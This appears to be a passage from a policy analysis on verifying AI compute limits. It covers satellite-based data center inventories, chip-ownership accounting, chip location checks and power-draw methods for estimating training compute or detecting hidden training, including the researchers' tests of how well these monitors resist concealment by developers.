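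The result depends heavily on the type of chip. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in the inventory, has about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.2 at Google's Omaha site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that between now and the third quarter of 2028 the site's IT power will grow by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, while its computing capacity grows more than fourfold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. An outsider who monitored only the cooling towers would miss most of the growth in computing capacity.

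### How accurate the estimates are

Based on product specifications alone, the real cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. This match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the analysts had adjusted the model using the same reference data after first finding larger errors. They more cautiously estimate that 80% of IT-power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, there is thus an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

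Independent evidence helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six sources on total power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and chose 147.

The errors can also be much larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, are harder still to assess because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them, although the group expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

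The inventory is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, the inventory covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is up from the roughly 15% that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported for the first 13 sites. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it says that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. A monitor who found an unlisted data center therefore could not treat its absence from the inventory as a sign of cheating.

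### Company announcements and satellite images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what companies and utilities had said about them.

One is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna, a large data center builder, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt facility. A satellite image from the day before supports this. On April 21, 2025, a press release reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and images from late May and June show builders laying what are probably concrete slabs. The Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was only nearing completion around August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised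 that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

So free and commercial images were good enough to catch a false or at least misleading claim. But Khazna exaggerated its progress, while a developer breaking a cap would want to understate its progress. The analysts also knew exactly where to look, because the company had announced the project. The study warns that it may not be feasible to find a large data center without already knowing its location.

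The other site is Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image marking an 8-megawatt substation and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. A later image shows a third substation about as big as the 150-megawatt one, which suggests another 150 megawatts. The utility had announced in May 2025 that it was building a substation to supply that amount, so the estimate was broadly right. An estimate based on cooling equipment was much looser, at 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole facility, against a published figure of 300.

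According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from images. The study agrees that satellites can't see chips, but argues that they are useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity.

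Epoch AI's method partly answers Heim and Pilz's objection, because it estimates power from cooling equipment and usually takes the type of chip from purchasing data, not from the image. This should work reasonably well for a company that buys its chips openly. But if the owner got its chips through undisclosed channels, the purchasing data would be wrong or missing, and the objection would apply in full.

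### The 10-megawatt floor

Small sites are much harder to recognize than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how the visible signs of a data center fade as it shrinks from 10,000 to 100 H100-equivalents. Cooling equipment is the most important of these signs.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
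|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Units much like ordinary packaged air conditioning | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings |

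A 10-megawatt data center needs only about 2,000 square meters, so it has far more cooling equipment than other buildings of that size. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 0.1 megawatts, the facility fits in a 12-meter container.

The main experimental support comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The classifier detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

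With only four sites, a classifier that could find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The largest missed site had only 3.2 megawatts, so the results don't show how the classifier performs between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The real floor could be 4 megawatts, or it could vary with the type of cooling. A perfect score above the floor is also uncertain. If it came from 20 sites, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

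Detection rates also don't account for false alarms. If a classifier applied to a whole country wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 warehouses and factories, someone would have to check those 1,000 buildings by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers draw power almost evenly day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A load of 0.1 megawatts is also typical of mid-size commercial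 customers, which number in the millions.

A state can photograph another state's territory from orbit without permission, so satellite images count as national technical means. Drones and aircraft need access to the airspace, and getting electricity records requires the utility's cooperation.

All these figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. Even the lower end matters for a training cap, since 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

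### Gas turbines in Memphis and generators in New Jersey

Images taken from the air have twice exposed power equipment that a data center was using without the necessary permits.

In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight over xAI's Memphis site showed 35 gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI's permits covered only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Satellite images could probably have shown the original 35 too, since turbines are large and have distinctive round exhaust stacks.

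The New Jersey case went a step further, because thermal images showed that the generators were running. DataOne is building a data center in Vineland that is supposed to supply Microsoft with computing power. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’* reported in August 2026 that a thermal drone had found at least 45 of the site's 62 gas generators running. None had a permit. On September 22 the state fined the company $1.07 million, its largest fine ever against a data center. *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026) reported that DataOne disagreed with the finding but said it would apply for permits, and that the state let the generators run for another 45 days in the meantime.

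The drone made the generators public, but it was not how they were discovered. The fine stems from a site inspection on July 29 (Hayes, 2026, *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*). The state says the generators were not there at the previous inspection, in December 2025. This seems to conflict with maintenance logs cited by Floodlight, in which the first generators appear to have started in October. Neighbors had been complaining about a constant hum since November, and thermal footage from a private data company appears to show 25 generators running in late June.

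Even counting from June, almost three months passed before the fine, which is long enough for a large training run to finish.

The images proved that the generators were producing electricity. Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026) puts the combined capacity of the 62 machines at nearly 123 megawatts, or about 2 megawatts each, so the 45 running generators could have supplied at most about 90 megawatts. A thermal image doesn't show how much power they were producing, whether it went to chips, to cooling or to testing equipment in a half-finished building, or whether any chips were training a model. The Memphis photographs prove even less about activity, because a turbine can stand on a site without running.

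These violations were easy to photograph because the rules banned large, hot machines that stood outdoors. Photographs can't directly show a violation of a compute limit, because the banned activity is a calculation.

The cases do show that grid data can miss electricity a site generates itself, because it never passes through the utility's meter. At Vineland, the utility's records could have been too low by up to 123 megawatts. Nearly 60 US data centers plan to build their own gas plants, according to research by the energy analysts Cleanview that Floodlight cites. Thermal satellites might detect some of this generation. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 meters. At that resolution, a generator the size of a tractor-trailer would cover only a few pixels, so the images might show that a row of generators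 is hot but probably not how many are running.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

A second approach subtracts the chips whose owners are known from the total that manufacturers have sold. If both counts were exact, the difference would be the most that anyone else could have.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, they count 15.7 million as traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound.

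The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. It also puts China's share of computing power at just over 5%, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million.

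Epoch AI estimated who owns AI chips without tracking individual chips to their buyers. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates production largely from chip companies' revenue and average prices, and most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership explains how it divides the total among buyers. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips by computing power, said that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over 50% of its data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI splits that share among the five using financial analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit each company's investment spending. For instance, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure implied that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending had fallen during an AI boom.

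This method is sensible for market research, but it gives a weak bound on hidden chips because subtraction magnifies relative errors. Even a 10% error in the estimate of total production would be 2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of the 3.36 million in the "other" category.

That category includes companies such as Tesla, whose holdings Epoch AI can estimate with confidence but groups with the rest to keep its charts simple. Most of the others are probably ordinary businesses that nobody has researched. So the remainder doesn't measure how many chips are hidden or show that any hidden cluster exists.

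It also doesn't rule out hidden clusters among the 15.7 million. Knowing that Microsoft or Google bought a chip doesn't reveal which building it went to, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover location. This is a serious gap for checking declared limits, because the known owners are the companies most likely to sign an agreement, and a bound calculated from the remainder applies only to everyone else. Five of the known owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

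The totals are also a year old, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled during 2025. The data center inventory allows a rough update. Its five largest sites average about 0.9 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, and older sites need more. At 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the 99 sites would hold about 16 million. If that is 46% of the total, the world now has around 35 million H100-equivalents, but the stated uncertainty in coverage alone allows anything from 20 to 53 million. An outsider could not tell from estimates this imprecise whether a million were missing.

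### Smuggling and chip location

Smuggling shows how many chips can go missing within those margins. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 in breach of US export controls. The estimate carries significant uncertainty. Reports for 2025 suggest at least tens of thousands more. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its figures for China, but they are presumably still in the world total, attributed to other owners, because Nvidia's revenue includes them.

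A hundred thousand chips could fill ten 10-megawatt sites, but they are at most 0.5% of the 20.2 million, far too few to affect an estimate of total production. Epoch AI is right that smuggling on this scale doesn't close the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American ones. It could still break a training limit, because one large cluster can be enough to do that.

Customs data could show which border a shipment crossed, which revenue data cannot. They are least reliable for smuggled chips, where they matter most, because smugglers have every reason to declare something else or nothing at all. Ordinary trade is also hard to follow because chip companies often deliver to server manufacturers instead of the final user, so a chip's first recorded destination may not be where it ends up.

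Software that checks a chip's location would be more direct. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometers away if the round trip takes 1 millisecond, and at most 1,000 kilometers away if it takes 10. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The method can show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, provided that nobody has copied its identity to another machine. It can't identify a building, and a chip that stops answering could have been smuggled, broken or switched off.

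A location check also needs the cooperation of the manufacturer or the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, most of which include a registry of chip locations. They consider tracking new chips from the factory much more promising than searching for existing ones, because so few companies make the essential parts. If every new chip went into a monitored building, outsiders would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement began. There are already many of these chips, and the number grows every month.

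### Capacity and use

Even a perfect inventory would show developers' computing capacity but not how they use it. According to Epoch AI, the 99 data centers in its inventory typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site could therefore do considerably more computing without adding cooling towers.

It is also often unclear who is using a data center's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies, and the terms for a particular building are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, around 30% of the world total. The 90% confidence interval for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind,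 cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI used reported figures to estimate that research and inference each took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, a split that satellite images could not have shown.

Outside evidence can support estimates of data center capacity in China, where company disclosures are scarcer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 5% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The site needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. An analyst who estimated the site's capacity from its power and assumed the latest Nvidia chips would have overestimated it by the same factor.

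The estimate relies on more than images. Epoch AI assumes that chips fill about 76% of the available racks, a figure reported for the surrounding development area. For another building, it started from a local government notice of completion and allowed three months to install servers.

Most of the evidence that the site is running comes from satellite images. In some, the fans on the cooling towers have colored blurs, a sign that they were turning when the satellite passed. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above the towers, and another shows cars parked in front of a building. From such signs, Epoch AI concluded that one building was operating by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. The signs are good evidence that the chips inside were producing heat, but the fans would turn the same way whether Huawei was training a new model or renting the chips to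 customers.

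## Experiments on reading computation from electricity use

Electricity use might reveal more about a chip's work than spinning fans do, because every operation takes energy. Several researchers have recently tested how much an outsider could learn from it. They ask how much computation ran, which matters for a cap on training compute, and whether that computation was training, which matters for a pause.

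The results depend heavily on where the sensor is. Some experiments used the sensors built into the chip, some clamped a probe around its power cable, and one simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center. The hourly or monthly total that a utility records for billing, which is the closest counterpart of a traffic count, is even further removed from the chip. A method that works well at the chip may therefore be of little use with the kind of indicator that worked during the pandemic.

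### Estimating the amount of computation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to measure a chip's power over time and multiply the energy used by the chip's efficiency, the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. The right efficiency is hard to find because it changes with the work. A chip also uses electricity to exchange data with its memory, and it loses some through leakage even when idle.

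In measurements taken during training, a server with eight H100s never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below the manufacturer's rating, although its chips were almost fully busy. The number of images processed at a time had a larger effect. Raising it from 512 to 4,096 cut the energy needed to train the same image classifier by a factor of four.

A test on two Nvidia V100s, an older chip that developers once used for frontier models, measured how accurate such estimates can be when the developer is honest. The tester ran 88 small training workloads ten times each, varying the model's size and shape and how much data it processed at once. A sensor on each chip's board reported its power twice a second, and separate software counted the operations the program required. The tester used two-thirds of the workloads to find the typical energy per operation, used that figure to estimate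 the compute of the remaining third, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

Estimates from power readings alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding data on memory activity and on traffic between the two chips raised the median error to 15.1%, while a small neural network that used all three kinds of data reduced it to 10.4%. An earlier version of the test, on a small single-board computer, had a mean error of 4.5%. The European Commission asks developers to estimate their own training compute to within 30%, and the estimates from power alone were usually closer than that.

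The test conditions were favorable, though. Every workload trained a language model in 16-bit arithmetic and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. The tester could also calibrate the method with similar workloads on the same two chips, which no customers were using. The test kept *a* nearly constant and *B* close to zero, in the earlier notation.

The tester then played a dishonest developer, excluding any tactic that would more than double the chip time needed. The median error rose to about 25% under the most effective tactic, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. A 41% underestimate would make a run of almost 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP appear to be just under 10^26. The neural network, which had been the most accurate on honest workloads, was the easiest to fool. Another tactic made the monitoring software record one run as four, which could hide a violation of a cap that applies to each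 run separately. One person with limited time played both sides, so a company with billions of dollars at stake would probably find better tactics.

### How much hidden computation a reading can miss

A few tactics that fail don't prove that every tactic would. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, therefore calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could miss in the worst case. They start from

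energy = cost per operation × number of operations + overhead

Overhead is the electricity used for anything other than computation, such as leakage and cooling. If each operation used a fixed amount of energy and the overhead were known, a verifier could subtract the overhead from the total electricity use and divide by the energy per operation to get the number of operations.

But the energy used per operation varies. A chip uses energy when its tiny electrical switches flip, and the amount depends on how many flip and on the square of the voltage. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. The number format made the most difference, a factor of 13.5, because a 32-bit multiplication involves many more switches than an 8-bit one. The values of the numbers made a difference of almost a factor of two,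 and the location of the data in memory made a difference of only 4%. The team could not vary the voltage, but estimates that it could add another factor of about 1.5.

Suppose the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic. The range of costs then narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, but the highest is still twice the lowest. Now suppose that a developer declares *D* operations and secretly runs *H* more. The most energy an honest developer could have used is

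highest cost × D + highest overhead

A verifier can't object to any reading up to this level. The declared work might really have needed only

lowest cost × D + lowest overhead

The difference between these two amounts is energy that could have gone to hidden work without raising suspicion. Dividing it by the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation gives a limit on *H*:

H ≤ [(highest cost − lowest cost) × D + (highest overhead − lowest overhead)] ÷ lowest hidden cost

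Time also limits hidden work, which can use only the capacity that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the hidden work can use at most 1 − *h*. Hidden work in a faster number format can perform more operations within that share, up to twice as many for 8-bit arithmetic on an A100.

The result, β (beta), is the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading can't exclude, as a share of what the chip could do running work in the declared format at full speed the whole time. For any given *h*, β is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit. More declared work raises the energy limit but leaves less time for hidden work, so the worst case is where the two limits meet.

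On the A100, the power and time limits meet when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. A hidden operation uses at least about 0.51 picojoules, so the uncertainty about each declared operation's energy is enough for (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 2.14, hidden operations. Multiplying by 0.42 gives hidden computation of 0.90 times the chip's capacity for declared work. Uncertainty about the overhead, which the researchers estimate at 41 watts, adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The time limit gives the same answer, since twice the remaining 58% is also 1.16. So in the worst case, a perfectly accurate power reading can't rule out hidden computation larger than the chip's capacity for declared work.

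That figure is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and nobody has shown that one program can achieve this. It also relies on the chip maker's stated top speeds. With the speeds the chip reached in the experiment, β would be 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much work could be hidden in practice by comparing pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with only declared work and one with extra hidden work. The most they hid was 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too high for checking a cap.

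A verifier can do better with more information. The table shows how β falls with each piece of information added to the earlier ones.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from repeating it on the verifier's own chips at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two language-model computations whose cost the researchers measured | 0.071 |
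| The chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

β falls to 0.34 only if the verifier repeats the developer's work, which requires the developer to hand over the program and data. The verifier must also know the chip's clock speed, because the voltage changes with it. No method for checking the clock speed from outside is ready for use, and without one β stays at about 1. The researchers also had to assume how closely the verifier's chips would match the developer's. Energy use agreed to within 2–3% on three more A100s, but the gap is probably larger between different models of chip.

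The largest drop in β, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute. The assumption is reasonable because the operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros and achieved nothing, while the language-model computations used at least five times as much. But the researchers measured only two language-model computations and don't claim that all useful work uses as much energy. If the verifier assumes only that the hidden work uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is likely for training a frontier model, β is 0.66, or 0.23 if the verifier can also repeat the declared work.

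All these values assume that the declared work ran. If a developer said its chips were serving customers when they were training a model, the declaration would be false and β would not apply. The measurements also come from only one model of chip, using its own energy counter. A meter on a building's power supply would also measure cooling and power conversion losses, which would make the overhead less certain and β larger. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the calculation to a whole facility.

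The V100 test's 12.9% error applies to a typical honest workload, so it is consistent with the value of β, which describes the worst a dishonest developer could do. A verifier who suspects cheating has to consider that worst case.

### Recognizing training at the chip

During training, a chip runs the model forward on some data, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the first step. This difference affects the chip's power draw, temperature and memory use, so a program can learn to tell the two apart from those measurements, without access to the model or its data.

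The readings closest to the computation come from the chip itself. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They tested nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, with 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their program for classifying the recordings was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training, and it wrongly flagged as training about 3% of the recordings in which none took place.

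They then spent five rounds trying to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. It learned to recognize every disguise it had seen. In the hardest test, an attacker who had studied the previous version of the classifier used a new disguise, and the classifier detected only 43% to 87% of the training. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, partly because the chips have to exchange data in recognizable patterns. This is encouraging, since frontier training always needs many chips.

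Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use puts a fundamental limit on how well training can be disguised. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a given text uses about three times as much energy as just processing it. But the argument works only if the verifier knows how much text the chip processed, because a chip serving three times as many users could use as much electricity as one that is training.

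A more basic problem is that the developer's own software reads these sensors and could report false values. The 98.2% figure therefore assumes hardware that protects the readings from tampering, and Kimpson and colleagues say such protection doesn't exist yet.

A verifier can avoid this problem by using its own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief, deep dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

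They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four different ways. Even when a disguise was new to it, the classifier detected at least 99% of the training for three of the four. For the fourth it detected only 48% to 88%, but adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer using one would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long to finish on the same chips.

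Both of these classifiers needed examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a current probe on one H200, but instead fitted the monitor only to permitted work (answering users, reading their prompts and sitting idle). It raised an alarm at anything else. The recordings totalled 23.4 hours, and those from one day included 188 usable episodes of training hidden within permitted work, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

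It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but it is too short to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour while the chip is active. Kimpson also used only one small model, whereas a real data center may serve many, and the verifier would have to record all of them.

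The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work that it learns from and uses to set its alarm threshold. If the reference leaves out some permitted work entirely, the monitor raises obvious false alarms. For example, after learning only from a chip answering users, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Other errors in the reference, which can happen without anyone cheating, are hard to notice because they produce no alarms. When the recordings of idle time helped set the threshold but the monitor hadn't learned from them, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work either.

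A reference that contains training can have the same effect. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all of the training in the hardest of the hidden runs. Testing with ordinary training would not have revealed the fault, because the monitor still detected over 99% of it. The reference can also go out of date quickly. With a short reference recorded on a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days, so Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions. The verifier would have to supervise every session.

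An alarm also reveals little about what the chip was doing. The monitor was in alarm almost all the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it couldn't distinguish that work from training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

### The pulse of a large training run

Putting a probe on every chip would be a huge undertaking at a site with 100,000 chips. One meter on the site's power supply would be much easier to install, but it would measure only the chips' combined power, without the fine detail that the probes recorded. A large training run may still be recognizable, because it makes thousands of chips work in step.

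In each training step, every chip computes on its own portion of the data, which takes a lot of power. The chips must then combine their results before any can continue. Power falls during this exchange and rises again when the next step starts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published descriptions in which this cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes up 55% to 80% of the time, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

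During training, the chips' power use rises and falls together, so the swing from 10,000 chips is 10,000 times that of one. If 10,000 servers answer users independently, their random ups and downs mostly cancel out, and the total fluctuates only about 100 times as much as a single server. Adding up many machines therefore makes training easier to detect against inference. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, the pulse was only about 0.4% of the power.

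The researchers had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated one. The main job used 90% of the peak power and was either a training run or inference for customers. In both cases, several smaller training jobs ran in the background. The task was to tell from five minutes of power readings whether the main job was training or inference.

A standard test for a pulse at one fixed rate detected 98% of training runs with a steady pulse but only 23% when the rate drifted by a moderate amount. The rate drifts when chips overheat or a slow chip holds up the rest. A second method, borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, allows for this drift. It divides each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each pulse rate is in each piece. It then looks for a strong pulse whose rate changes only gradually from one piece to the next.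 This method detected at least 96% of training runs, even with the largest drift tested, and wrongly flagged 1% of the recordings without a main training run.

A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to follow a repeating pulse in power use. If a pulse repeats exactly once a second and the meter also takes one reading a second, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the power looks constant. In the simulation, the method detected nearly all runs at two readings a second but only 33% at one. At two readings a second, a pulse faster than once a second appears as a slower one, but the method still finds it. If the meter filters out such fast changes, it needs about 3.4 readings a second.

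Each reading must also cover a short enough time. Many meters report average power over some interval, and an average over a full cycle mixes the high and low phases. The share of a regular pulse that remains after averaging is

|sin(π × f × T)| ÷ (π × f × T)

where *f* is the number of pulses per second and *T* is the length of the averaging interval in seconds. For one pulse a second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of it, and averaging over a full second leaves nothing. Detection in the simulation fell from 94% to 32% between these two settings, even though the meter was still taking 20 readings a second.

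Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the pulse. In 43 of the 46 combinations of method and strength, the detector still found at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. The most effective concealment they found, a variant of one of the eight methods, hid 73% of the recordings. But a training run lasts much longer than five minutes, and when the detector combined the evidence over time, it caught 44% of the runs hidden this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The combined test wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of simulated days without a main training run. By comparison, a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would mean almost three false alarms a day at one site.

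For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence didn't build up over time, so this test would never have flagged them, even though frontier training takes months.

With this kind of concealment, training a model to the same quality took 93% more compute, or about 81% more after the researchers adjusted the training settings to suit it. They measured this on a model with 30 million parameters, more than ten thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1, and the increase could be quite different at the frontier. A company in a commercial race would hesitate to nearly double the cost of its largest training run, but a government that considered the model vital to its security might well accept it.

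A more serious weakness of the simulation is that the researchers designed the inference load themselves and didn't check it against real data, whereas they based the training pulse on published measurements. If real inference has regular rhythms of its own, the false-alarm rate would be higher than 1%. The researchers acknowledge that this could happen, for instance when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight. Equipment that smooths power draw could cause the opposite error, a missed detection, by removing the training pulse altogether.

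Even a reliable detector would suit only some kinds of limit. It could help check a pause on training at a site that should be running only inference. A cap on training compute allows smaller runs, whose power draw also pulses, and the pulse doesn't show how many operations a run has used. To estimate that number, the verifier would still need to use total energy, despite the uncertainty in β.

### Why utility totals lose the pulse

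Hourly electricity totals are of limited use for detecting AI training because the power changes that distinguish it happen within a second. If a site's power swings between 100 and 70 megawatts once a second during training, then by the formula above, averaging over an hour leaves less than 0.01% of the swing, or about 3 kilowatts. Averaging over a month leaves a few watts. Cooling alone could easily vary by far more than that from hour to hour, so no analysis of the totals could recover the swing.

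If the computing phase takes two-thirds of each cycle, this site uses 90 megawatts on average, or about 65 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month. A site that draws a steady 90 megawatts to serve customers uses the same amount.

The total might still fall after a real pause. Rahman and Tajdari mention evidence from Microsoft's data centers that inference draws less power than training, so a site that switched from training to inference could use less electricity. But a drop in customer demand would look much the same, and a company that was adding chips could pause training while its electricity use kept rising.

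Slow readings are less of a handicap for estimating the amount of computation. β is calculated from only the total energy over the whole period, and Kimpson and colleagues show that second-by-second readings add nothing to it if the energy per operation can vary freely. Real chips can't change their behavior quite so freely, so a fast meter would probably help somewhat. But a utility total also covers everything else in the building. Under Epoch AI's assumed ratios of total electricity use to computing equipment's use, that equipment might account for 83% of the electricity or only 71%. This adds to the uncertainty about the energy per operation.

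A fast meter on the site's power supply could record the pulse in electricity use without revealing the model or its data. But someone has to install it, protect it from tampering and make sure it covers every source of power, including any generators on the site. Unlike traffic counters and billing meters, which were already in place for other purposes, this meter would require the agreement of the developer or its government.

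## Studies of AI bans and restricted releases

Electricity use is little help in checking a deployment restriction, so outsiders have to look for traces left by users of public chatbots, such as website visits, app installs and chatbot output pasted into their work. Researchers have used such traces to study several bans. The closest parallel to a lockdown is Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023, which began suddenly on a known date while neighboring countries kept access.

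### Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT

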